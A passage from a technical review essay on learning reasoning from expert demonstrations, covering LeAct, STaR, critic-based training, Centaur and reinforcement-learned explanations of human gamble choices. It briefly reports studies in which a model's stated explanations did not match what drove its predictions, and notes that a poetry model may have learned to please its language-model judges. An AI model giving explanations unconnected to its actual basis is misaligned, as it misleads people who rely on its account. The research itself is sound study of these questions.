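After ordinary training, the lookahead text did not help with search questions and helped only slightly with mathematics. Zhang and colleagues describe predictions that looked plausible but had little connection with what would happen. Next-token training can easily produce this failure, because the layout and stock phrases of a prediction are the same in every example and a model can learn them quickly, while the correct prediction is different each time.

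The fall of 0.8 points is smaller than that description suggests, and after reinforcement learning the model with lookahead text scored slightly higher on search questions, at 47.0 against 46.1. The data are stronger evidence that the text added little than that it did harm.

This is still evidence against expecting a modest set of written reasons to make a model reason. It does not favour training on actions alone, because the remedy that worked was adding much more text about the future to the training data. That text was also well grounded, since its writer could see how each trajectory continued. A reason for colouring a row yellow lacks that check, because the recording may never show whether the reason was right.

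### Other explanations for the gains

The models with reasons differ from their action-only counterparts in other ways too.

| Comparison | Source of the reasons | Does the model write reasons when it acts? | Other differences from the action-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Usually | Cleaner data, other added training data |
| Men and colleagues | Templates based on the game's rules | Yes | More text to learn from |
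| Paglieri and colleagues | The larger model that played the game | Yes, when it chooses to plan | Different prompt, more text to learn from |
| Lu and colleagues, driving and LIBERO-Plus | Separate annotations | Not necessarily | More text to learn from |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | No | An additional training target |

The source of the reasons matters because a strong model can pass on its own knowledge. Claude's explanation of why somebody opened a particular menu may include information about the software that was in neither the recording nor the smaller model. Likewise, its explanation of the bookkeeper's yellow rows would include general knowledge of accounting, whether or not the bookkeeper had used it. This knowledge may be very useful, but a gain from it does not show that the smaller model has recovered the demonstrator's reasoning. Wang and colleagues' largest model,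 which reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, also trained on 8,000 trajectories produced with the help of o3, an OpenAI model.

Men and colleagues' experiment rules out this explanation for the game they studied, because the reasons came from the game's rules. For office work, a fair control would be to have the stronger model write an equal amount of accurate text about each screen, without giving any reason for the action. If that text helped just as much, the benefit would come from the stronger model's knowledge of software. Another option is to have the student model write the reasons itself, as LeAct does.

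Extra text may also help by protecting abilities that the model already had. A click takes only a few tokens to describe, while a thought can take hundreds, so most of the training signal comes from the thoughts. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated general text also slightly improved their agent, and Paglieri and colleagues found that plans kept their model closer to the original. Together, these findings suggest that some of the benefit comes from continued training on language. That probably doesn't explain all of it, at least for robots, because the content of the text made a difference in both Li and colleagues' experiment and *EgoLAP* when the rest of the training stayed much the same.

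Extra computation is the easiest of these explanations to test, and the robot experiments are evidence against it for simple tasks. It remains a serious possibility for the long crafting tasks and for Crafter, where the models trained on reasons also wrote text while they acted.

Wang and colleagues' weak result with actions alone is limited evidence against the scale-only view, because their half a million actions are very few compared with the 11 million hours of recordings behind FDM-1. Mazzaglia and colleagues found some support for the idea that more action data can replace reasons. Adding written thoughts raised success on LIBERO from 92.1% to 93.7% when the model had no earlier robot training. When it had already trained on a large robot dataset, it reached 95.3% with or without them, although there was little room left for improvement.

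Lu and colleagues' driving result suggests the opposite. Their policies trained on 3.8 million driving events, by far the largest set of demonstrations in these robot comparisons, and the reasons still added about six points. A decisive test would be to train models on increasing amounts of the same recordings, with and without reasons, and see whether the gap closes. There appears to be no published test of this kind near the scale of FDM-1.

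## Methods that reconstruct reasoning from expert actions

In most of the experiments with written reasons, the reasons came from a stronger model or from the rules of a game. Some researchers take a middle position between the two views, in which the expert's actions are the only outside supervision, but the learner has to write reasons for them and then train on what it wrote. A model can write many reasons for any action, and most of them are poor, so these methods depend on how they select the reasons to train on.

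### From STaR to latent thoughts

In *STaR*, an early method, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, about ten questions with worked reasoning. The model then wrote reasoning and an answer for thousands of other questions, for which the team had only the correct answers. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process with the improved model. This is a form of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on the best of its own attempts, as judged by some check.

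A question the model never gets right contributes nothing to this loop. For such questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and left the hint out of the training example. They call this rationalisation. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, 12.5 points higher than a model trained to give the answer directly.

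Checking the final answer is a crude way to filter out bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so worthless reasoning followed by a random guess passes a fifth of the time. If the only question is whether the bookkeeper coloured a row yellow, such reasoning passes half the time.

Later work moved from questions to ordinary text. Quiet-STaR (2024) used reinforcement learning on pretraining text to teach a model to produce "thought tokens" that improve its reasoning. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan, Band and colleagues treat a web page as the compressed result of its writer's thinking. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, fill in the missing background and reasoning between passages of mathematical web text, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after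 training on the raw text. But a model trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the text scored 19.4%, so much of the gain may come from having a stronger model rewrite the text.

Ruan and colleagues then tried training the small model without the stronger one. After a small amount of initial supervision, the small model generated its own thoughts for each passage and was trained on them. It improved over at least three rounds, and improved more when it sampled more candidate thoughts per passage.

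Later papers use similar ideas. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) trains on questions and answers alone, with no expert reasoning and no program to check the answers. *MIRTH* (2026) trains robot policies without written reasoning. It adds tokens to the policy and trains their activations to be informative about both the scene and the robot's movements.

### How LeAct scores an explanation

LeAct applies the same approach to silent experts, such as a program that solves poker. Yang and colleagues start from the hidden-variable formula, with z as a written explanation:

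p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The goal is to maximize the probability of the expert's action y given the situation x, which is a sum over all possible explanations z. There are far too many explanations to compute this sum directly. Sampling them from p(z | x) is also inefficient, since a model that plays badly will rarely write a good reason for a good move. LeAct therefore shows the model the expert's action and asks it to explain it.

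Let q(z | x, y) be the probability that the model writes explanation z when it can see the action. These samples are biased, because the model has seen the answer, so each one needs a corrective weight:

w(z) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y)

The average of w over explanations drawn from q is exactly p(y | x). Dividing w by p(y | x), which is the same for every explanation of a given action, splits it into two factors:

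w(z) / p(y | x) = [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)] × [p(z | x) / q(z | x, y)]

The factor on the left measures how much the explanation helps the model choose the expert's action. Its logarithm is LeAct's score:

Δ(z) = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

The factor on the right compares how likely the model is to write the explanation when it hasn't seen the action and when it has. Yang and colleagues leave this factor out because it is hard to compute, and they argue that it rarely changes the ranking.

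This is probably the weakest step in the derivation, because the missing factor would penalise explanations that the model could write only after seeing the answer. For example, "The answer is yellow" raises the probability of yellow as much as any argument could, but a model that had not seen the answer would be unlikely to write it.

In the poker experiments, the team reduced this risk by hiding exactly how often the expert takes each action. If the expert folds 60% of the time and calls 40%, the model is told only that the expert folds often, calls sometimes and never raises. To score well, the model has to write an explanation that helps it produce the right percentages.

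In one example, the player holds a seven, the shared card is a three, and the opponent has bet. One explanation that scored above zero was that the player has no pair, the bet suggests a strong hand, and a raise would mostly make weaker hands fold while stronger ones stayed in. An explanation that only restated the expert's choice scored around zero or below.

### One round with four candidates

Suppose the bookkeeper colours a row yellow for a large invoice from a new supplier. To set a baseline, the model writes several explanations without access to the bookkeeper's action and predicts an action after each one. Suppose the average probability of yellow is 0.20. The model is then given the bookkeeper's action, yellow, and writes four candidate explanations.

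| Candidate explanation | Probability of yellow, given the explanation | Score Δ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is unusually large | 0.60 | +1.10 | Yes |
| The supplier is new and needs checking | 0.50 | +0.92 | Yes |
| The invoice arrived on a Tuesday | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| The bookkeeper likes a tidy sheet | 0.10 | −0.69 | No |

The top score is log(0.60 / 0.20) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. If training used these scores as weights, the four explanations would get 43%, 36%, 14% and 7% of the weight. LeAct simplifies this by keeping at most two explanations with positive scores and weighting them equally.

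The model then trains on the surviving explanations. It learns to write the explanation and then the expert's action when given only the row. It also learns to write the explanation when given both the row and the action, which should improve the candidate explanations it generates in the next round.

The standard for keeping an explanation rises as the model improves. If this training raised the baseline to 0.55, for example, an explanation that brings the probability of yellow to 0.50 would now have a negative score, so the model would discard it.

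Both explanations, the size of the invoice and the new supplier, remain after the first round. The score measures how useful an explanation is to the model, so it does not show which one the bookkeeper had in mind.

### Results in games and cube stacking

Yang and colleagues tested LeAct with Qwen3-8B on six games and a robot simulation. Four of the games are versions of Leduc Hold'em, a tiny form of poker with one private card per player and one shared card. The others are Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and Flop Hold'em, a larger poker game with about a billion situations in which a player must make a decision. The expert actions for the games came from programs that compute optimal or nearly optimal strategies. In the simulation, a robot arm stacks cubes, and the expert actions came from successful attempts by three leading language models.

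LeAct was compared with behavioural cloning on actions alone and with expert iteration. In expert iteration, the model wrote eight explanations for each situation without seeing the expert's choice. It then trained on the two explanations that led to action probabilities closest to the expert's.

Lower is better for both measures in the table. Exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could win against a strategy. Divergence is how far the model's action probabilities are from the expert's, and is zero when they match.

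| Task | Measure | Actions only | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 4,032 situations | Exploitability | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, 47,040 situations | Exploitability | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, 79,872 situations | Exploitability | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice, 24,576 situations | Exploitability | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Flop Hold'em, unseen situations | Divergence | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
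| Leduc, unseen card ranks | Divergence | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| Cube stacking, unseen tasks | Cubes placed correctly (higher is better) | 39.8% | 43.6% | 57.8% |

The first four rows test how well a model reproduces a strategy it has trained on. In the smallest game, plain imitation was enough and beat LeAct, because the model could memorise the whole strategy. The two were about equal in the next size up, and imitation failed in the largest version. Imitation also did badly in a three-player version with only 13,878 situations, where LeAct came close to the expert, so size alone doesn't explain its failures.

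In Flop Hold'em, the models faced situations they had not trained on. LeAct's probabilities diverged from the expert's about an eighth as much as those of the model trained on actions alone. When the two played each other, LeAct won about six big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. Expert iteration apparently lost to the action-only model even though its probabilities were closer to the expert's, so lower divergence does not guarantee stronger play. The unseen situations were a random sample, and many probably resembled situations from training.

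Playing with unseen card ranks is a better test of transfer. The models trained on a deck of twos, fours, sixes, eights and tens, then played with threes, fives, sevens, nines and jacks. Someone who understands that a pair beats a single high card, and that high cards beat low ones, should adapt easily. LeAct's divergence was 0.716, about a third of the other methods' but still large. Yang and colleagues describe this as less catastrophic failure rather than clean transfer. They contrast it with 0.037 for ranks seen in training, but that figure appears to measure exploitability, so the two are not directly comparable.

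LeAct was tested on unseen cube tasks that none of the three leading language models had solved. It placed more cubes correctly than the best of their attempts, which scored 49.2%. But the model LeAct started from already scored 48.2%, higher than either alternative, so LeAct's own rounds of training added about ten percentage points.

On the other 26 cube tasks, LeAct placed 35.3% of the cubes correctly on average, compared with 54.5% for the model it started from, but its best attempt out of 64 was better, at 88.5% compared with 82.3%. Oddly, LeAct's average was lower on tasks its teachers had solved than on tasks they had not, though the two averages may not measure quite the same thing.

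The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table, because each result comes from a single training run and the team reported whichever of up to three rounds scored best on the evaluation.

### What the score and the starting explanations contribute

Yang and colleagues tested whether the score helped by replacing it with random ranking. They used the Leduc game with 47,040 situations and kept one explanation per situation. The model trained on the highest-scoring explanations played better than the one trained on randomly chosen ones, so training on more text cannot fully explain LeAct's advantage.

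The action that follows the explanation in the training data mattered just as much. The table shows exploitability in the same Leduc game after two rounds, starting from 1.670.

| Method | Trained to output the expert's probabilities | Trained to output the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LeAct | 0.157 | 1.057 |
| Expert iteration | 1.028 | 0.443 |

LeAct did better than expert iteration only when it trained on the expert's probabilities. When it trained on its own probabilities, 93.6% of its explanations repeated the expert's exact numbers. The prompt did not include these numbers, but the model had already roughly learned them in earlier training. The factor missing from the weight might have penalised such explanations. In the successful version, explanations that did not quote the expert's numbers were more common and had higher average scores.

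The supervision also did not come entirely from actions. Qwen3-8B could not write useful explanations of these games at first, so it started from explanations written by leading models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. For the Leduc game with 47,040 situations, these models wrote about 1,400 examples of reasoning before acting and 1,400 of explaining a known action. For Liar's Dice, their examples covered every situation.

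The initial explanations may account for some of LeAct's lead over training on actions alone, but not for its lead over expert iteration, which started from the same explanations. They also weaken Yang and colleagues' claim that the method needs neither human annotators nor a stronger language model.

Recordings of people would be harder to learn from than a poker solver's output. A solver gives the probability of each action in every situation and makes few mistakes, whereas a recording shows only one action, which may be wrong. The person may also have acted on something the recording leaves out, such as a phone call in which a supplier admitted a double charge. A model could propose such a call as the reason for many yellow rows, and the explanation would score well because it makes yellow more likely. But most of those rows involved no such call, so training on the explanation could teach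 the model to invent phone calls.

### Training a reasoner against a critic

Another way to learn from expert answers is to train a model to produce answers that a critic cannot tell apart from the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both the reasoner and the critic. As the reasoner, the model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. As the critic, it compares this answer with the expert's, both unlabeled, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic does not receive the reasoning.

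The critic earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the reasoner earns 1 when the critic picks the wrong one. In an arithmetic experiment, a tie earned the critic 0.55 and the reasoner 0.6, so a critic that is less than 55% sure earns more on average by declaring a tie. Without this option, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the reasoner's reward noisy.

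Cai and colleagues derive the method from inverse reinforcement learning. They want to maximise the probability L of the expert's answers (strictly, its logarithm), but this again requires a sum over every possible line of thought. They avoid the sum by learning a reward function r for answers and training the reasoner to earn it. If the reasoner is optimal for the current reward, the direction that increases L is

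∇L = (1/β) · (E_expert[∇r] − E_model[∇r])

where β controls how closely the reasoner has to stay to the original model, and E denotes an average over the expert's or the model's answers. The formula raises the reward for answers like the expert's and lowers it for answers like the model's. When the two sets of answers are indistinguishable, the terms cancel and the reward stops changing. As with other inferred rewards, this one need not be the expert's real goal.

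The method was tested on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem from a short prompt, and GPT-5 compares it with a published poem. The table gives accuracy on the first two tasks and, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons that the model's poems won.

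| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Expert answers alone | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered explanations of the expert's answers | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| Critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

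In Countdown, the critic was nearly as useful as a program that checks answers. The model also learned to search, although the expert answers contained no searching. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it wrote out one combination after another and found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while the model trained on answers alone stayed at 40.7%.

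The written search contained errors. In the same example, the model described results of 36 and 50 as "too low" when the target was 24. It still found the answer by trying enough combinations.

Two of the failures in the table are relevant to LeAct. Training on unfiltered explanations made the model much worse at Countdown than training on answers alone, which supports the view that selecting explanations is necessary. But a reward very similar to LeAct's score also achieved almost nothing in Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the original model could not write good explanations or give informative probabilities. It wrote its thoughts without seeing the answer and had no explanations from stronger models to start from. The same reward helped in mathematics, where the model was larger and already solved 44% of the problems. A score like LeAct's therefore probably works only if the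 learner can already write some useful explanations.

The critic's success also depends on what it can examine. It can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, much as an answer-checking program would. A click gives it very little to examine, because the bookkeeper and the model can colour the same row yellow for different reasons. A finished ledger or report would give it more to examine.

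The poetry result is encouraging because no program can check a poem. But one language model served as the critic and another as the judge, so the trained model may have learned to write poems that language models rate highly. The rewards also fluctuated during poetry training, and Cai and colleagues found it hard to tell what the critic was rewarding.

### Learning a reward for each step of reasoning

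A critic given only answers cannot identify where the reasoning went wrong. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic that scores the reasoning itself. Their data include the experts' written reasoning, so the critic does not learn from actions alone, but the work shows how a model can learn to judge reasoning when it has some examples.

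Their critic gives each token a probability D that it belongs to good reasoning. The reward for the token is

r = log D − log(1 − D)

which is about +2.2 when D = 0.9, zero when D = 0.5 and −2.2 when D = 0.1.

The hard part is deciding what to count as good reasoning. If all the expert's reasoning counts as good and all the model's as bad, the critic can succeed by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also counted the model's reasoning as good when it reached the expert's answer. For more bad examples, they corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning, such as by changing a number. In a test on school mathematics problems with a smaller model, judging the model's reasoning by its answers raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Much of the useful information therefore came from the final answers, as in *STaR*.

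For each combination of three models and three sets of questions, they trained a critic in three ways, with rewards on every token, at intervals or only at the end. The best version beat imitation of the expert's reasoning in seven of the nine combinations. Rewarding only the end of the reasoning usually worked best. On the school mathematics problems, for example, one model's accuracy was 85.8% with the best version, 70.1% after imitation and 38.4% with a reward on every token.

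The learned reward was also useful after training. When a model wrote 16 solutions and the critic chose one, accuracy was up to 17.4 points higher than with a random choice, and it was higher in 26 of 27 cases. The critic could also find mistakes planted in correct solutions with up to 86.1% accuracy when any guess close to the mistake counted, compared with about 56% by chance. When guesses could be off by only one token, the best critic was right 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

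A learned reward could be useful where written reasons are scarce. Researchers might learn one from a few hundred recordings in which people explained their actions, then use it to choose between reconstructed reasons for a much larger set of recordings. The reward would need to transfer well to the larger set. In the team's tests, rewards learned on one set of questions helped to choose between solutions to questions in another set.

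### Why both sides can claim the results

The structured view has the most direct support. In the larger games, mathematics and poetry, models that wrote reasons did better than models of the same size trained on expert actions or answers alone. Designers had to give the models space to write reasons, provide a way to choose between them and, for LeAct, supply some to start with. *Position* (2026), which argues against using large language models for every business task, makes this case theoretically. It uses the same hidden-variable formula and says that a teacher's outputs give the student only "a projection of the teacher's internal computation".

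Supporters of scale can reply that nobody supplied the experts' reasons. The poker solvers' actions were enough to show which of the model's explanations were useful. Larger models may also be better at using this information. On DeepMath, the critic's lead over the best other method that did not check answers grew from 3.6 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 8.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. But these are pretrained language models, so the results are not evidence that models can learn reasoning from actions alone.

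People could disagree in a similar way about the robot experiments of Lu and colleagues, in which training on reasons helped even a policy that never received them as input. One side can point out that the reasons still had to be in the training data, and the other that the policy acted without them.

The results count most against the claim that behavioural cloning is enough at the sizes tested so far. They count less against the claim that actions contain the necessary information, because LeAct and the critic both extract more from the same actions than cloning does. Some of this advantage may come from the extra computation that writing before acting allows, but that cannot explain LeAct's lead over expert iteration, which also writes before acting.

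Yang and colleagues used only one size of model, so their experiments do not show whether the gap between LeAct and cloning would close with scale. In the small game of Leduc, the gap can close when the model has enough capacity to memorise the whole strategy. In a game with a billion situations, or in office work, a larger model would have to generalise to close it.

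## Explaining human decisions, and whether stated reasons are the real ones

People are less consistent than poker solvers. A person who faces the same two gambles twice may choose differently the second time, and two people may make the same choice for different reasons. But researchers can ask people why they acted, which they can't do with a solver.

### A model trained on ten million choices

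In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and each participant's choices. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines, and each line of the record gives the machine they chose and the points they won.

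The team then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on this text. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses. This is behavioural cloning, where the state is the instructions and the participant's history so far.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives the average loss per response (lower is better).

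| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training on other numbers | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means the model gave the participant's actual response a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for a loss of 0.56. Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than the specialised models did in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

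The comparison may favour Centaur. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants. Such a model cannot adjust to an unusually cautious person, whereas Centaur can infer caution from the person's earlier choices. For the test with three slot machines, the researchers used a specialised model fitted to a task with two. Its loss on the test was 0.98, only a little better than the 1.10 from random guessing.

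Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play three games by itself, continuing from its own choices. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it scored about as well as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and was about as willing to try the less familiar machine. In another study, of economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, much as the human participants had. The 64% comes from this one study, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* later presented it as a result for a whole series of experiments.

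### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without using the considerations that led to them. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still outperformed the specialised models without a task description, but without the history of choices it did worse than those models on some tasks.

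A participant's past choices can be useful for predicting the next one. If a participant chooses between two options and repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model that predicts from this pattern alone has an average loss of 0.50, without any information about what the options are.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. They compared its normal performance with three altered versions of the input:

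- With no instructions, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With a false instruction always to press J, it also outperformed them on all four.
- With everything removed except the list of choices, it outperformed them on two.

In all four tasks, Centaur did best with the original text, so it does use some of the other information. But Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

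The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The text that followed it still showed a participant pressing various keys, so a sensible observer would infer that the participant was ignoring the instruction and predict accordingly. Removing the instructions has a similar problem, because the remaining text often reveals the task. The list of bare choices is stronger evidence. If habits such as repeating or alternating are enough to beat a specialised model, beating that model is poor evidence that a language model has learned people's reasons.

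A policy can use history without taking a shortcut, though. For example, it might infer what a bookkeeper has in mind from the morning's rows. Centaur is taking a shortcut if it infers only a pattern in the key presses, rather than a consideration that would still apply if the task changed.

Centaur's own play is informative because it cannot rely on a real participant's choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people well but behaved differently from them when it had to generate every choice. In the horizon task, players have either one or six free choices, and trying an unfamiliar machine is more worthwhile with six. Centaur did not try unfamiliar machines more often when it had six. In a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, it made many more errors than people do, often because it kept using the old rule.

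The horizon result partly conflicts with the one Binz and colleagues reported. They compared total scores and an overall measure of exploration, while *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* examined how choices changed with the number of turns left. A model can match people's average score and still not explore for the right reason, which is that there is time left to use what it learns.

Bowers and colleagues make a broader criticism in a commentary also titled *Centaur*. They argue that the model's designers never tested it severely and that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. They also found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

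### From a good prediction to an explanation

Binz and colleagues present Centaur partly as a tool for finding explanations. In their main example, people learned which of four experts approved of each of two products, then had to pick the better product. The experts' reliability ranged from 90% for the first to 60% for the fourth.

The team asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain people's choices. One explanation was that people count the approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This predicted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the explanation did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals, apparently because a more reliable expert had approved it.

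This suggested a compromise between counting approvals and following the best expert. Let σ be the importance of following the best expert, from 0 to 1. The four experts' weights are then

w = σ · (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8) + (1 − σ) · (1, 1, 1, 1)

and a product's score is the sum of the weights of the experts who approve of it. Suppose the first and fourth experts approve of product A, while the second, third and fourth approve of B. Counting favours B by three to two. But if σ is above 0.8, the first expert's opinion matters enough for A to win. The new formula predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and a person can read it.

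Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules instead of weighting the experts' ratings by reliability and adding them up, but the formula does not establish this. When σ is 0.9, the weights are about 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Someone who used neither rule but trusted the experts in those proportions would make exactly the same choices. The data are evidence against the weights in the original study (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but they are equally consistent with a mixture of two rules and a single rule whose weights fall more steeply. This is a small example of the ambiguity that the theorems on inferring goals describe.

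A language model can now search for such formulas without a person. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly rewrote a formula to fit the choices that Centaur predicted but the formula missed. After five rounds, the best formula predicted the choices slightly better than Centaur when the comparison penalized complexity. Many of the formulas gave extra weight to the best expert, so people's choices probably do follow this pattern, whatever mental process produces it.

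Other critics doubt that Centaur is a step towards explanation at all. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed, but Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), they argue that Centaur performs one task, continuing a story about a participant, rather than 160. They count the procedure an agent uses as part of the task, so their argument is about how Centaur works and does not challenge the breadth of its predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism.

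When The New York Times (2025) asked Binz about the criticism that prediction is not understanding, he agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. His team appears not to have published a formal reply to the later critiques. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider research programme, since they tested only four tasks.

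### Rewarding explanations that predict choices

Xie and Zhu, who criticised Centaur's reliance on history, also helped develop an alternative in which the model must write an explanation before each prediction. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used choices13k, a large collection of decisions between pairs of gambles. In one problem, option A is a certain $27 and option B is a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% of people chose B.

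The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, reads the two options, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the percentage of people who chose each. If it predicts a proportion o for option B and the real proportion is p, the main reward is

R = 1 − |o − p|

There is also a small reward for putting the reasoning and the prediction in the right format. Nobody supplies or grades the reasoning itself.

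For each problem, the model writes 12 answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If it wrote only three answers to the problem above, predicting 60%, 75% and 40%, their rewards would be 0.89, 0.96 and 0.69, averaging about 0.85. Training would make the second answer and its reasoning more likely, the first slightly more likely, and the third less likely. LeAct's score also rewards explanations that lead to the right action, but its model is given the action before writing them.

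Zhu and colleagues trained on 13,102 problems and tested on 1,462 others. For comparison, they trained two copies of the same model to predict the percentages directly. One was trained in the usual way to copy the format of the training examples, and the other used Centaur's method, which counts only the human data in the loss.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
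|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 0.0694 | 26 |
| Trained to predict directly | 0.0144 | 12 |
| Trained to predict directly, Centaur's method | 0.0155 | 12 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 0.0148 | 12 |

The differences between the three trained models are small enough to be due to chance. Writing explanations therefore did not improve accuracy, and it required much more computation. An earlier neural network designed for such gambles did better than all of them, with an error of 0.0113.

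Explanations made predictions less accurate for a weaker model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Its error was 0.0526 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.016 after training to predict directly. In its reasoning, the model failed to work out the average payoff of each gamble. Zhu and colleagues think this kind of training mostly draws out ideas that a model already has. They doubt that it could have led a model to discover prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, if the model's pretraining text predated the theory.

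The experiment provides only limited evidence about the scale-only view. The trained model explained people's choices using ideas such as risk aversion and loss aversion, but psychologists had already written about those ideas at length, and the model was prompted to act as a psychological theorist.

### Judging the explanations

Zhu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, to compare explanations from before and after training, with the final predictions hidden. The volunteers preferred the trained model's explanation 61.5% of the time, a little better than chance. They were judging which explanation was more reasonable, and a reasonable explanation can be false. GPT-4.1 also rated the explanations during training. Its ratings rose a little at first, levelled off and then declined slightly.

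A more informative test swapped the reasoning between models. When the untrained model continued from the trained model's reasoning, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model continued from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695, almost exactly the untrained model's own error. The trained model's predictions therefore depended heavily on the text it had written.

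This shows that the text influenced the prediction, but not which part of the text did. The researchers removed the final figures before the swap, but the reasoning often ended with a judgement of how strongly people would favour one option. A sentence like "most people will prefer B" could largely determine the prediction, even if the reasons before it had no effect.

The most revealing tests used invented data with a known cause. In one, the percentage of people choosing each gamble depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had, and more people chose the simpler gamble, the one with fewer outcomes. If A had one outcome and B had two, two thirds chose A, whatever the amounts. The model's reward approached 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the ideas it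 mentioned most. The model could predict the choices accurately while mostly writing about considerations that had not affected them.

When Zhu and colleagues instead generated choices from a rule that always picks the higher average payoff, the explanations soon focused on average payoffs, but they still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which plays no part in the rule. The team suspects this was partly because the prompt still described the task as predicting human choices. When the percentages were random, the model predicted 50% every time and its reasoning turned into gibberish. The reward therefore pushes explanations towards the true cause, but good predictions do not guarantee a correct explanation.

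The 71% of people who chose option B may have had different reasons. Some may have compared average payoffs, while others liked the chance of winning $92. An explanation of the group's overall choice may therefore be wrong about most of the individuals in it.

### Reasons people gave at the time

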